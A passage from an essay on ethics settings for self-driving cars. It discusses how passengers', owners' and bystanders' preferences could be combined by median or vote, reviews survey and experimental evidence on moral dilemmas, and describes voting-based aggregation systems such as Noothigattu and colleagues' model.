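A dial may not give passengers the kind of control that matters. In *Autonomy and Automation*, Fossa (2022) sees a threat to personal autonomy if people other than the passengers choose the values for unavoidable collisions. But he doubts that letting passengers choose preferences in advance is enough to remove that threat, and thinks shared control of the driving would serve this kind of autonomy better. Shared control would exclude many people who cannot drive because of a disability, and they gain the most freedom from a fully automated car. For them, the indirect control a dial offers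 may be the only control available.

### Children, guests and hired cars

Elections usually exclude children because they lack the capacity to make reasoned judgments. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under fifteen, but he thinks excluding children may matter little if their parents have standing, since parents care so much about them. In the example, excluding Ben changes the car's decision, because he would vote to swerve but his mother, voting for him, makes the car stay.

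Baum also describes proxy measurement, in which one person states the view an absent person would hold. By that standard, Chloe should report what she thinks Ben would want, not repeat her own 0.9, but nobody can check that she does. A safer solution is to replace the child's vote with a fixed ballot at 0.5. With Ana at 0.2 and Chloe at 0.9, the median is 0.5, so the car stays, and neither adult gets a second vote.

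Adult guests are a simpler case. Passengers have a claim to a vote mainly because they are at physical risk, and a guest is at as much risk as the car's owner. An owner who is riding along can reasonably claim more control over the route or tyre wear, but not a larger say in who gets injured.

In a hired car, the company's interests may differ from those of everyone on the road. Riehle suggests in a blog post that a taxi company could find the financial risk of a passenger's death easier to manage than that of killing pedestrians, which would give it a reason to choose a low setting. He expects passengers to object, and imagines them storing their moral values on a phone and placing it on a reader when the ride begins. If strangers shared a taxi, it would still need a rule for combining the values on their phones.

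Companies also have an interest in speed. WSJ's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) points out that fast routes let a robotaxi make more trips and more profit but might be more dangerous. Passengers may want speed too. A teaching case in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes a passenger who chooses "fastest route", repeatedly asks the taxi to drive faster after it slows near a school, misses a train by three minutes, and complains that the option was misleading. But if "fastest" had meant ignoring the school, one passenger's schedule would have determined the risk to the children there. A fleet could let passengers choose among routes while keeping its own speed limits near schools and cyclists, as long as it tells them about the limits beforehand.

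### When the owner and the passengers disagree

An absent owner can claim a say because the car is her property and she may have to pay for what it does. Omoju Miller, a machine learning engineer at the software company GitHub, proposed that people choose a "morality mode" for their cars (Fortune, 2019). Under her proposal, the owner of a car in an aggressive mode would be liable if it hit another car.

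Holding the owner liable seems fair when the owner chooses the mode. If the passengers choose, Eva pays for a decision she did not make. If Eva chooses and Chloe gets hurt, Chloe might have avoided the injury with a different owner. Money can make up for Eva's loss more fully than for Chloe's, and the passengers could agree to cover Eva's costs when they change the mode. Liability therefore gives the owner a good reason to demand insurance or set limits, but a weaker reason to decide how much physical danger other people should accept.

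The table compares six arrangements for Ana (0.2), Ben (0.4), Chloe (0.9) and Eva (0.7). Ben is an adult again. In the last column, the car can also brake, with the same risks as before.

| Arrangement | Joint setting | Swerve or stay | With braking available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers alone, by median | 0.4 | Swerve | Brake |
| Owner alone | 0.7 | Stay | Stay |
| One vote each | Between 0.4 and 0.7 | Tie | Brake ties with stay |
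| Two votes for the owner | 0.7 | Stay | Stay |
| Passengers within the owner's limits of 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.5 | Stay | Brake |
| Owner's setting, disclosed before boarding | 0.7 | Stay | Stay |

Giving Eva a second vote to break the tie gives her almost complete control. Her two votes work like the two fixed ballots that a regulator could place at 0.5, so the three passengers can move the joint setting away from hers only if they all prefer settings on the same side of it.

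Limits give the passengers more say. With a range of 0.5 to 0.8, the median of 0.4 moves up to 0.5. The car then stays in its lane if it can't brake, but if it can, it does what the passengers would have chosen by themselves. With a median, it makes no difference whether the car limits each passenger's setting or only the median itself, but with an average it does. Limiting each setting first gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, with an average of 0.6, while limiting only the average leaves it at 0.5. A car that can brake would stay in its lane at 0.6 and brake at 0.5.

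The two ends of the range also need different justifications. An upper limit of 0.8 protects people outside the car, who have no vote. A lower limit of 0.5 prevents Ana and Ben from accepting more danger to spare a stranger. Eva might defend the lower limit as protection for Chloe, who has not agreed to that danger, but it is harder to defend if all the passengers want a lower setting. An owner could also make the range so narrow that the passengers decide nothing. To prevent this, a regulator would have to require a minimum width.

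If Eva discloses her setting before the trip, passengers who dislike it can decline the ride. This comes close to the informed consent that Millar wants, and the passengers don't need to vote. Ana might refuse to ride at 0.7, even though that setting protects her, because she doesn't want a car to hurt a cyclist for her sake. Eva would have to explain the setting through examples, since most people would learn little from the number 0.7. Passengers can realistically decline only if they can get another car in time. A person on the way to hospital, or in a neighbourhood without buses, may have to accept whatever setting the car has.

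### The cyclist has no vote

The cyclist has no vote and can't decline the ride. Baum traces the appeal of following people's views to the idea that individuals should have a say in decisions that affect them, and this decision affects the cyclist at least as much as the passengers. The passengers' main argument, that their own bodies are at risk, applies equally to the cyclist.

Suppose that swerving would endanger only Chloe, who has the seat nearest the wall. Ana and Ben could outvote the only passenger at risk. We could avoid this by weighting each person's vote by the risk that the decision poses to them. Chloe's vote to stay would have a weight of 0.55, the cyclist's vote to swerve would have 0.45, and Ana's and Ben's votes would have none. The car would stay in its lane, as it would with an impartial setting. If everyone at risk votes for their own safety and each vote counts in proportion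 to the risk, the result is always the option with the fewest expected injuries. A car cannot poll the people in the street, but a rule that minimises expected injuries would give the same result as this poll.

A market in cars gives people outside the car no such weight. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes a hypothetical case by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in which two companies' cars each prevent 80 of every 100 road deaths. The 20 people who still die are 10 passengers and 10 pedestrians with the first company's cars, but 2 passengers and 18 pedestrians with the second's. Buyers would choose the second company.

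Selfish settings can also increase total harm. Bracanović summarises an argument by Gogoll and Müller (2017) that personal ethics settings would create a prisoner's dilemma. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as a problem in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each has an incentive to defect, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

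In this example with invented numbers, each person has a one-in-a-million chance per year of being the passenger in a car that must kill either its passenger or two people outside. Each case involves one passenger and two outsiders, so the same person has a two-in-a-million chance per year of being one of the outsiders. The table shows one person's yearly risk of death, in millionths.

| | Everyone else's car minimises deaths | Everyone else's car protects its passenger |
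|---|---|---|
| This person's car minimises deaths | 1 | 3 |
| This person's car protects its passenger | 0 | 2 |

Whatever other people do, this person is safer in a car that protects its passenger. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone's risk is 2 instead of 1. Gogoll and Müller argue that even people who begin with a moral setting would eventually switch, because selfish drivers take advantage of them. They conclude that the state should impose a mandatory ethics setting that minimises harm for everyone affected.

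Combining the preferences of each car's passengers does not solve this problem. If three passengers all want protection however much it harms others, any rule that respects their unanimity will give them that protection. Selfishness is not the only cause of extra injuries, since Ana and Ben's majority for swerving also makes an injury more likely. If the goal is to minimize injuries, settings of 0.2 and 0.9 can both lead to the wrong choice.

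Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, also reject free individual choice. They expect people to program cars to save themselves, their families and people like them. They compare the problem to reducing carbon emissions, where everyone would like others to make the sacrifice. They would allow governments to use incentives or even coercion if the public will not buy the more ethical car.

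One objection to a mandatory setting is that it saves nobody if people refuse to buy the car. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports that any mandated setting attracted fewer hypothetical buyers in the United Kingdom and Japan than a car with no setting specified. Suppose self-driving cars prevent 80 of every 100 deaths under personal settings and 82 under a mandatory one. The mandatory setting then saves fewer lives overall if it reduces the number of such cars by more than about 2.4%. This argument is serious while most people still drive themselves, but it weakens once self-driving cars are normal, and the study claims the advantage for personal settings only "at least in the first instance". It is also unclear how the argument applies to taxi passengers, who do not buy the car and may never ask about its setting.

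Another reply is that the state should not prescribe people's ethics. Bracanović reports that a German government ethics commission warned in 2017 that a state doing so would be acting very paternalistically. This objection is strongest when the passengers are accepting danger to themselves, as Ana and Ben would, and weak against a limit on the danger they can impose on a cyclist. The law could therefore set a default and an upper limit, and let the passengers vote on settings up to that limit. If the limit were 0.5, Chloe's setting would count as 0.5 and the median would still be 0.4, so the car would swerve. The law would then prevent selfish settings, but not the additional injuries that result from generous ones.

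### Cars with no ethics settings

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings. He proposes cars with no ethics settings, meaning no programmed rules for choosing one human life over another. He argues from both deontology, which judges actions by duties and rights, and utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on everyone's well-being.

He objects to personal settings because a passenger who programs a car to kill others to protect himself uses them merely as a means, since nobody can presume that they consent. He also argues that personal settings would increase the number of deaths, but this assumes that the settings would be mostly selfish, which does not fit Ana or Ben.

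Bracanović argues that mandatory settings would also use people merely as a means, and would take moral decisions away from them. He adds a utilitarian objection. Most utilitarians would not let a surgeon kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients, because people would then live in fear of hospitals. Bracanović compares a mandatory setting to the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer selects healthy people at random as organ donors. In both cases, someone dies because they happen to be outnumbered. Supporters can reply that a mandatory setting would reduce fear by making everyone safer. Bracanović answers that the same could be said of the survival lottery, which people would still find unacceptable.

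The comparison seems weak for an unavoidable crash. The hospital visitor was in no danger until the surgeon chose him, whereas the car's occupants and the cyclist are already in danger from the same event. The comparison is stronger if the car mounts the pavement and kills a bystander to save several people. Bracanović says his aim is conceptual and that he has not tried to show how afraid people would be.

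He accepts that a mandatory setting would prevent more deaths than having no setting, but thinks avoiding the moral damage justifies the additional deaths. Even without ethics settings, however, someone has to decide what the car does when a cyclist appears. If it is programmed always to brake in its lane, the risk falls on whoever is ahead. The car's normal speed and passing distance also divide risk. Under his proposal, passengers would no longer decide what the car does in emergencies, but someone would still have to make these everyday choices.

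### Does a vote make the decision right?

The result of a vote could still be wrong even if everyone with a claim to be counted took part. Bracanović makes this point about mandatory settings, arguing that a referendum on sacrificing passengers would not settle whether it is right to do so, just as a referendum on abortion or capital punishment does not settle whether those practices are right.

Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, also denies that majority support is enough to justify forcing everyone to comply. But he sees the car's behaviour as a political question as well as a moral one, because a fleet's rules bind people who disagree for good reasons. One of his examples is whether self-driving cars should turn left across oncoming traffic or take the safer but slower route around the block. He thinks a good arrangement has to respect reasonable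 disagreement, leave individuals free to decide within reasonable limits, and come from someone with the authority to impose it. A private company may lack that authority even if its rule is correct. Letting passengers set at least some driving parameters is one way to meet these conditions.

In an earlier paper, Himmelreich argued that the car's values were a matter of social choice, since no moral principle has unanimous agreement and a solution needs broad acceptance. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that broad acceptance is necessary but not sufficient, because there would be a moral reason to reject an immoral rule even if a society collectively preferred it. He adds that the public accepts laws against theft and murder that rest partly on moral arguments. He concludes that the problem has a social choice element but is not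 essentially about combining preferences.

A vote can miss the moral difference between killing people and letting them die, as one of Keeling's examples shows. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. The car can brake and let him hit and kill them, or accelerate into him, killing him but saving the crowd. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, because requiring it to kill someone is too demanding. Everyone at risk is outside the car, so if Ana, Ben and Chloe all add up harms, all three formulas favour killing the motorcyclist, and so does any rule that respects their unanimity. The formulas don't include whether the car kills people or lets them die, so no method of combining their scores can take that into account.

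Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue more generally that deriving ethical rules from people's preferences commits the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what ought to be done solely from facts about what is the case. The fact that most people would save one kind of person over another does not by itself show that a car should. If a culture valued members of a minority less, a car that followed the culture's average preferences would do so too. Leaving race out of the survey avoids that result, but this is an ethical decision that does not come from the data. Kim and colleagues doubt that any method of combining preferences escapes this problem, including the voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues designed for self-driving cars.

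A designer can avoid the fallacy by adding an ethical premise. Kim and colleagues consider the premise that machines should reflect the preferences we observe in people, and reject it because people often behave badly. A narrower and more plausible premise is that adults may decide, within limits, how much danger to accept for themselves. Respect for autonomy is one of the three principles that Kim and colleagues defend, and applying it requires knowing what the passengers want. On this view, a vote to swerve gives the car permission to expose the passengers to a risk, but doesn't show that swerving is right. The permission is incomplete if Chloe has not agreed to abide by the vote. A vote also gives no permission to endanger the cyclist, so staying in the lane needs a different justification, such as a public rule that also protects the passengers when they are on bicycles.

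Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure for making such public rules, called collective reflective equilibrium in practice. It starts with large surveys of public preferences. Policymakers remove unreliable answers, such as those that depend on the wording of the question, and check that the rest represent the whole population. They then compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories, ideally after citizens' juries have discussed them. A preference gains support from each theory that agrees with it, and policymakers reject any preference that most reasonable theories oppose, however popular it is. The resulting policy goes to the normal democratic process.

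Savulescu and colleagues try this on the Moral Machine's results. Respondents preferred to save more people instead of fewer, and both utilitarianism and contractualism support that preference. Contractualism here means judging a rule by what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be passengers or pedestrians. Respondents also preferred to save women over men, but someone who did not know their own sex would reject that preference, and utilitarians have no reason to accept it. When only some theories support a common preference, the procedure gives no definite answer. It also depends on experts to decide which theories are reasonable, which again raises the question of whose views should count.

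This procedure is far too slow to use for each carload, but it could set the limits within which passengers vote. In *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) count the opportunity to influence public decisions about transport as part of human autonomy, alongside control over one's own driving. Cyclists and pedestrians could take part at that stage. If the public process produced a range from 0.3 to 0.7, Ana's setting would rise to 0.3 and Chloe's would fall to 0.7, but Ben's would remain the median and the car would still swerve. If it produced Eva's range of 0.5 to 0.8, the car would not swerve.

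## Surveys and experiments: how far people disagree and how groups settle it

The settings of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 are invented. A designer choosing between the median, the average and a fixed public limit needs to know how far apart real passengers are, and whether they change their answers in a group. Most of the surveys below asked whether a car should sacrifice its passengers to save others. None asked people to set a dial, so the answers give a rough picture of how much passengers would disagree.

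### What people approve of and what they would buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of people in the United States. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey, with 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose as the number saved increased, reaching about the level of the first survey.

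If people add up harms as the knob's formula does, these answers translate into settings. Someone with setting *w* gives up one occupant for *n* pedestrians when *w* is less than (1 − *w*) × *n*, which means

$$w < \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The limit is 0.5 for one pedestrian and 0.91 for ten. Chloe, at 0.9, is just under the limit for ten, so she would give up an occupant to save them. The table combines the two surveys, and its last column shows where the median would fall if three people drawn at random shared a car.

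| View of sacrificing one passenger | Implied setting | Share of people | Share of three-person cars with this median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right even for one pedestrian | Below 0.5 | 23% | 13% |
| Right for ten pedestrians but not for one | 0.5 to 0.91 | 53% | 72% |
| Wrong even for ten | Above 0.91 | 24% | 15% |

Passengers would disagree over the ten pedestrians in about 55% of these cars, even though three quarters of the population hold the same view. Friends and relatives probably resemble each other more than strangers do, which would lower that figure. The dial describes the people in the last row poorly. Approval levelled off at about three quarters even with up to 100 pedestrians at stake, so a quarter of people would need settings of around 0.99. More likely, they reject the trade altogether. One such passenger can greatly change the average of a group's settings, but not the median.

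In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else. They rated the sacrifice as less moral with a family member aboard than when they imagined being alone, but still above the midpoint of the scale. They also still approved when the companion was a co-worker. The ratings may have dropped partly because the car would kill two people instead of one.

Respondents were much less willing to sacrifice passengers when asked which car they would buy. On a scale of 1 to 100, the median likelihood of buying was 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians, and 19 for one that would sacrifice the respondent and a relative. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. They gave the one that killed its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 when asked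 what they would buy.

A car that asks passengers what is right may therefore get lower settings than one that asks what they want to ride in. Passengers' settings also depend on who is riding with them. If Ben and Chloe were related and having her aboard raised his setting from 0.4 to 0.5, the median would also rise to 0.5 and the car would stay in its lane. A car that reused the setting from Ben's solo trips would miss this change in his preference.

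### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) assigned people in Germany the role of passenger, pedestrian or uninvolved observer. In two experiments (325 and 365 participants), the car carried one passenger and had one, two, five or ten pedestrians in its path. In two more (312 and 388 participants), it carried one, two, five or ten passengers and had one pedestrian in its path. Participants had 15 seconds to decide whom the car should sacrifice.

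In all four experiments, people in the pedestrian's role were the most willing to sacrifice the passengers, and people in the passenger's role were the least willing. People in different roles agreed more as the two groups became more unequal in size. Most people in either role were willing to die to save several people in the other, and observers mostly sided with the larger group. The differences between roles support giving people outside the car some influence over the limits on its settings, because passengers' answers are a biased estimate of what everyone on the road wants.

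With one life on each side, most participants preferred to sacrifice the passenger, except in the passenger group of one of the four experiments. In the American survey, only 23% approved of the same sacrifice. On the dial, the typical German answer is below 0.5 and the typical American answer is above it. In the example, whether the car swerves depends on whether the median is above or below 0.45. The studies differ in country, wording and answer format, and they don't show which of these differences caused the gap. A regulator who based a default on one study could choose the opposite of what the other supports.

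The experiments with up to ten passengers concern adding up harms. Each participant answered alone and did not have to deal with a fellow passenger who disagreed, so the experiments don't show how people sharing a car would combine their views.

People might also claim to be more generous than they are. To test this, Mayer and colleagues asked 1,380 people to imagine being a pedestrian whose death would save five passengers. One group was asked directly whether they agreed that the car should sacrifice the five. The others saw the same statement alongside one about their month of birth, and said only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two. Using public birth statistics, the researchers could estimate how many in this group wanted to be saved without learning any individual's view. The share was 41.0% when people were asked directly and 40.1% when they were asked indirectly, so embarrassment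 in front of researchers does not seem to explain why most people gave the generous answer, though embarrassment in front of Chloe, who might be the one to die, could be stronger.

### Different countries and different settings

The Moral Machine collected almost 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* summarises the strongest preferences as saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for saving the most lives was much stronger in a Western group of countries than in an Eastern group that included Japan, China and India. The Eastern group had a stronger preference for saving pedestrians. These averages for large populations do not show how much two people from the same country differ.

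The paper containing that summary also reports its own survey, in which 186 people in the United Kingdom and 346 in Japan said which setting they would choose if they were buying a car. The last two rows of the table show how the choice changed when respondents imagined a young relative who was often in the car or often on foot.

| Choice | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most people | 45.7% | 24.6% |
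| Save the occupants | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Save the pedestrians | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Save the occupants, with a young relative often in the car | 57% | 40.2% |
| Save the pedestrians, with a young relative often on foot | 50% | 74.3% |

Three strangers from the British sample sharing a car would have a 12% chance of all wanting the same setting and a 27% chance of wanting three different ones. For the Japanese sample, the figures are 20% and 18%. Majority voting also magnifies the effect of the relative. In Britain, the share of people who would save the occupants rises from 23% to 57%, while the share of three-person cars with a majority for doing so rises from 14% to 60%.

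The gap between approving and buying was much smaller in Britain and Japan than in the American surveys. In Britain, 55.3% thought all cars should save the most people and 45.7% would buy such a car. In Japan, 54.6% thought all cars should save pedestrians and 56.9% would buy one that did. The gap in the American surveys may therefore depend partly on the wording or the country.

The survey also measured strength of preference in money, by asking respondents to choose between cars with different settings and prices. The average British respondent disliked switching from a car that saves the most people to one that saves pedestrians as much as a price rise of £10,700, while the average Japanese respondent liked the switch as much as a price cut of £4,180. Adding up preferences requires a common unit. Money provides one, but it gives more weight to passengers who can afford to pay more. Figures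 above £8,000 are extrapolations, because the survey never offered a larger price difference.

The lower demand for cars with a mandated setting suggests that people dislike having a setting they disagree with. It isn't evidence that they want to choose the setting themselves or share the choice with other passengers, and the survey didn't include a question about who should choose it.

Bonnefon and colleagues asked about regulation in their last two surveys. Among 376 people, average support for a law requiring cars to sacrifice passengers stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. Among 393 people, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for a regulated one. Respondents were rejecting one particular government rule, and might have welcomed a law that protected passengers. In *‘That’s just weird’*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) interviewed 46 experts who develop,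 deploy or regulate self-driving cars. The experts regarded humans as ultimately responsible for what the cars do in a collision, but this does not settle which humans should decide.

### Small risks in ordinary traffic

Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, studied small risks of death rather than certain death, which is an extreme test of generosity. They asked 1,807 people in Germany, representative by age, gender and region, to position a self-driving car between two other vehicles on a sideways scale with 99 steps. The risk of a collision was very small and lowest in the middle, but any collision would kill everyone involved.

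On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more occupants, which slightly raised the overall risk of a crash but made the worst crash less likely. For each one-point increase in the ratio of occupants, participants moved an empty self-driving car about 2.2 steps, compared with 1.6 steps when they imagined themselves inside it. The difference was not statistically significant, though the study may have been too small to detect modest self-protection. Participants seem to have understood the risk they were taking, because 92% of those in a follow-up knew that the middle was the safest place for them.

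Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about small risks than about certain death. If so, passengers may find it easier to agree on everyday driving than on emergencies. Because a car's sideways position is a single number, the car could also ask each passenger for a preferred position and take the median. But the participants risked nothing, and Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with people who lose money whenever "their" car crashes.

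### What a pooled model hides

Using survey answers in a car requires turning them into weights. Gros and colleagues recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, 78% of them students, and based their pooled weights on the choices of 87. Each participant made 24 choices between two outcomes of a car's decision, which differed in physical harm, psychological harm, legality, environmental harm, the victim's responsibility and the victim's age. Their model correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices held back for testing, compared with 50% for guessing.

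This figure could come from people who share the same weights but answer carelessly, or from people who are perfectly consistent but disagree. In the example, Ana and Ben always choose to swerve and Chloe always chooses to stay. The best single prediction for all three is "swerve", which is right only 67% of the time even though none of them has made a mistake. A pooled model describes neither Chloe's preferences nor how far they are from the others', and a car with three passengers needs both.

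The Dutch participants disagreed a great deal, although they were mostly students at one university. They scored 0.29 on a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Gros and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values, because the participants had passed attention checks. However, some participants said they might answer differently if they saw the same case again. To separate disagreement from inconsistency, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions repeatedly and estimate weights for each person, or at least for groups with similar views.

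People's choices may also have differed from their stated principles. When asked which attributes a car should never consider, 21% of respondents named legality, yet the pooled weights penalise illegal manoeuvres heavily. Those respondents may have ignored their own principle when choosing, or the other respondents may have outweighed them. It is impossible to tell which from the pooled weights.

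Two design decisions limit how a car could use this model. The model applies a fixed rule before the weights, so an option with no injury or a minor one always ranks above an option with a serious injury or a death. No participant had to weigh a serious injury against, say, a legal violation that would prevent it. The model also uses one scale for physical harm, with no separate weights for people inside and outside the car, so it cannot be used to determine anyone's setting *w*.

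### When one person has no single answer

Even a separate model for each passenger assumes that each has one definite view. Flanigan and Si (2026) question this assumption in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They suppose a person has several priorities, such as saving the most people and protecting family, but no settled way to trade them off. Someone asked to choose between their mother and a thousand strangers may then have no answer they would stand behind, and a survey that forces them to pick records a firm preference they do not have.

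Their evidence for this kind of conflict comes from 20 interviews about who should receive a donated kidney. In 18 of them, the participant showed some sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or objecting to having to choose. People may be similarly conflicted about cars. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports that about 40% of respondents in a follow-up to the Moral Machine chose to treat both groups equally once the survey allowed it.

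Flanigan and Si define conflict by comparing the net strength of a person's considerations with their total strength. Ben's concern for people outside the car counts for 0.27 towards swerving, and his concern for people inside counts for 0.22 towards staying. The net is 0.05 out of a total of 0.49, or about 10%. The figure is 53% for Ana and 83% for Chloe. In one set of simulations, Flanigan and Si use a cut-off of 25%, which would put Ben in conflict but not the other two. When Ben has to choose, swerving wins by two votes to one. If the car let him say he was in conflict and abstain, the vote would be tied at one to one.

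In those simulations, artificial respondents had to choose even when they were conflicted or indifferent. Some tossed a coin, some followed their most important priority, and some favoured whichever option resembled them. The learning program treated all the answers as sincere. Its later decisions lost 0.5% to 2.6% of the value at stake on average, but 17% to 39% in the worst case. The small average loss is reassuring for everyday driving, but crashes are rare and unusual, so the worst case may matter more for them.

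Allowing "I can't decide" as an answer also helped the program learn faster. In one simulation with a fairly high rate of indecision, it estimated the weights accurately after about 25 questions, while 100 forced choices were not enough. Flanigan and Si point out that real people may use the option to avoid thinking. Twenty-five questions is also a lot for someone getting into a taxi, though reasonable for someone setting up a profile at home.

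A second problem is that, even if everyone were decisive, a question about a single crash could not reveal preferences about the whole pattern of decisions, such as a wish that the car should not always put the risk on the same group. Ben might be happy to outvote Chloe once but object if she lost every time. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of single-crash questions can reveal some of these preferences. They suggest first asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using comparisons to estimate the weight of each priority.

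### Groups that have to agree

Passengers could also talk and agree on a setting before they leave. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, compared individuals' judgments of moral dilemmas with those of small groups that had to reach a consensus. They ran the comparison once face to face and once online, according to Keshmirian (2021) in *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*. The groups were more utilitarian, meaning more willing to accept harm to a few people to save more.

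But discussion did not change what people privately thought. According to the highlights reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), individuals agreed to a group judgment that they did not necessarily accept themselves. Groups also felt less stressed than individuals after responding.

If Ana, Ben and Chloe behaved like these groups, they might agree aloud to stay in the lane, because that makes an injury less likely. If the car then took a secret vote, Ana and Ben could still vote to swerve. A designer therefore has to decide whether the spoken agreement or the secret vote counts. All three consented to the agreement, which is a reason to count it, but Ana may have consented only because disagreeing was awkward.

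It is uncertain which way discussion moves people's moral judgments. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* supports the original finding that groups are more utilitarian than individuals, but explains it differently. Groups responded more strongly to consequences, but cared no less about moral norms and were no less reluctant to act. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* found the opposite in adults, who chose the utilitarian option less often in a group than alone. The number of adolescents choosing it hardly changed, because similar numbers switched in each direction. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that a conversation before the trip will make passengers' joint setting more impartial.

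In all these experiments, the people deciding were in no danger themselves. Passengers are discussing their own deaths and those of the people beside them. Someone who would accept a group's decision about strangers out of politeness may resist one about her own child.

In separate experiments, Keshmirian found that people assign less punishment to someone who causes harm with others than to someone who does so alone. The public might therefore blame Ana and Ben less for a swerve they both voted for than it would blame a single passenger who had set the dial. This could make passengers more comfortable with voting, and also less careful.

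### How people combine other people's tastes

In another kind of experiment, people see everyone's preferences and choose for the group. In Masthoff's *Group modeling*, participants saw how much each viewer liked each television programme and picked a sequence for the group to watch. They cared about fairness and about avoiding misery for any viewer. Some of their choices matched averaging, which is equivalent to adding up the scores, or "least misery", which is maximin. Others matched "average without misery", which drops any option that someone rates too low and averages the scores of the rest.

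Addition and maximin keep the car in its lane for Ana, Ben and Chloe, and so does average without misery if it allows scores up to at least 0.36. People who saw the full scores might therefore find the majority's decision to swerve unfair to Chloe, which would give some support to rules that count strength of preference. However, Masthoff's participants could compare viewers easily because every viewer had rated the programmes on one scale, whereas the passengers' scores share a scale only by convention.

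Television also differs from a crash because a viewer who dislikes one programme may get a favourite next, so a sequence can be fair even if no single programme is. The choice also harms nobody outside the room. Shared decisions about speed, route or passing distance recur throughout a trip, so the car could give each passenger a turn, as with television. But these decisions still affect cyclists and pedestrians, whose preferences are missing from the ratings.

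### From imagined crashes to real passengers

Answers to hypothetical questions can show which considerations people recognise and roughly how widely opinions differ, but not what people would accept for a car they were about to ride in. A stated intention to buy is weak evidence of a purchase, especially for a product that most respondents had never used. Bonnefon and colleagues also warned that the gaps they found in 2015 might not last.

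Virtual reality makes the situation more vivid, though participants still know that nobody will die. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of such experiments, argues that realistic settings can give engineers more reason to rely on the results. Mayer and colleagues describe one experiment in which people who saw the accident from the passenger's seat were less willing to send the car off a cliff than people who saw it as pedestrians. However, Gros and colleagues note that more immersive presentations often make people more utilitarian.

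None of the studies described here put real passengers with conflicting settings in one vehicle, so they provide no direct evidence on whether people exaggerate when they know the car will average their settings, or whether someone in Chloe's position would accept being outvoted or rather get out. Researchers could study this without staging a crash. Three people could privately choose how much room the car should leave when it overtakes a cyclist, learn which rule will combine their choices, have a chance to revise them, and then ride together on a closed track with a dummy cyclist. Comparing their choices before and after they learned the rule would directly measure how much people exaggerate under each rule.

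## Computer systems that combine people's preferences: what the tests found

Until someone runs such an experiment, the closest evidence comes from computer systems that learn people's preferences and combine them. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built an early one for cars from 1.3 million people's answers to the Moral Machine survey. They reasoned that since ethicists cannot agree on the principles a car should follow, the car could follow an estimate of what society would choose. It would do so only when it could not avoid harm and the law did not settle the case.

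### From survey answers to a decision

The first step was to collect comparisons through a survey, which showed users 13 dilemmas per session, each with two outcomes. This produced 18,254,285 choices, or about 14 per person. Noothigattu and colleagues described each outcome with 23 numbers. The numbers represented whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many belonged to each of 20 types (such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs), and the total number of victims.

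The second step was to learn a model of each voter, consisting of one weight for each of the 23 numbers. An outcome's value to the voter is the weighted sum, plus some random noise because people do not answer consistently. The probability that the voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is then

$$P(x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

where β is the voter's list of weights and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a difference of 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. The program looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

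A car has no time to consult 1.3 million models in an emergency, so the third step was to average all the lists of weights into a single list in advance. Feffer and colleagues criticised this step for giving minorities less than their share.

In the last step, when a decision is needed, the car uses the averaged weights to represent an electorate whose members differ only by random noise, and has them vote on the available manoeuvres.

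### Why the vote is fast

Carrying out this vote literally would be slow, because voters can rank ten manoeuvres in 3,628,800 ways and the car would have to count how many voters hold each ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues avoided the count by using a property they called swap-dominance. Braking swap-dominates swerving if every ranking with braking above swerving is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. For example, if 30% of voters rank the options brake, swerve, stay, then no more than 30% can rank them swerve, brake, stay.

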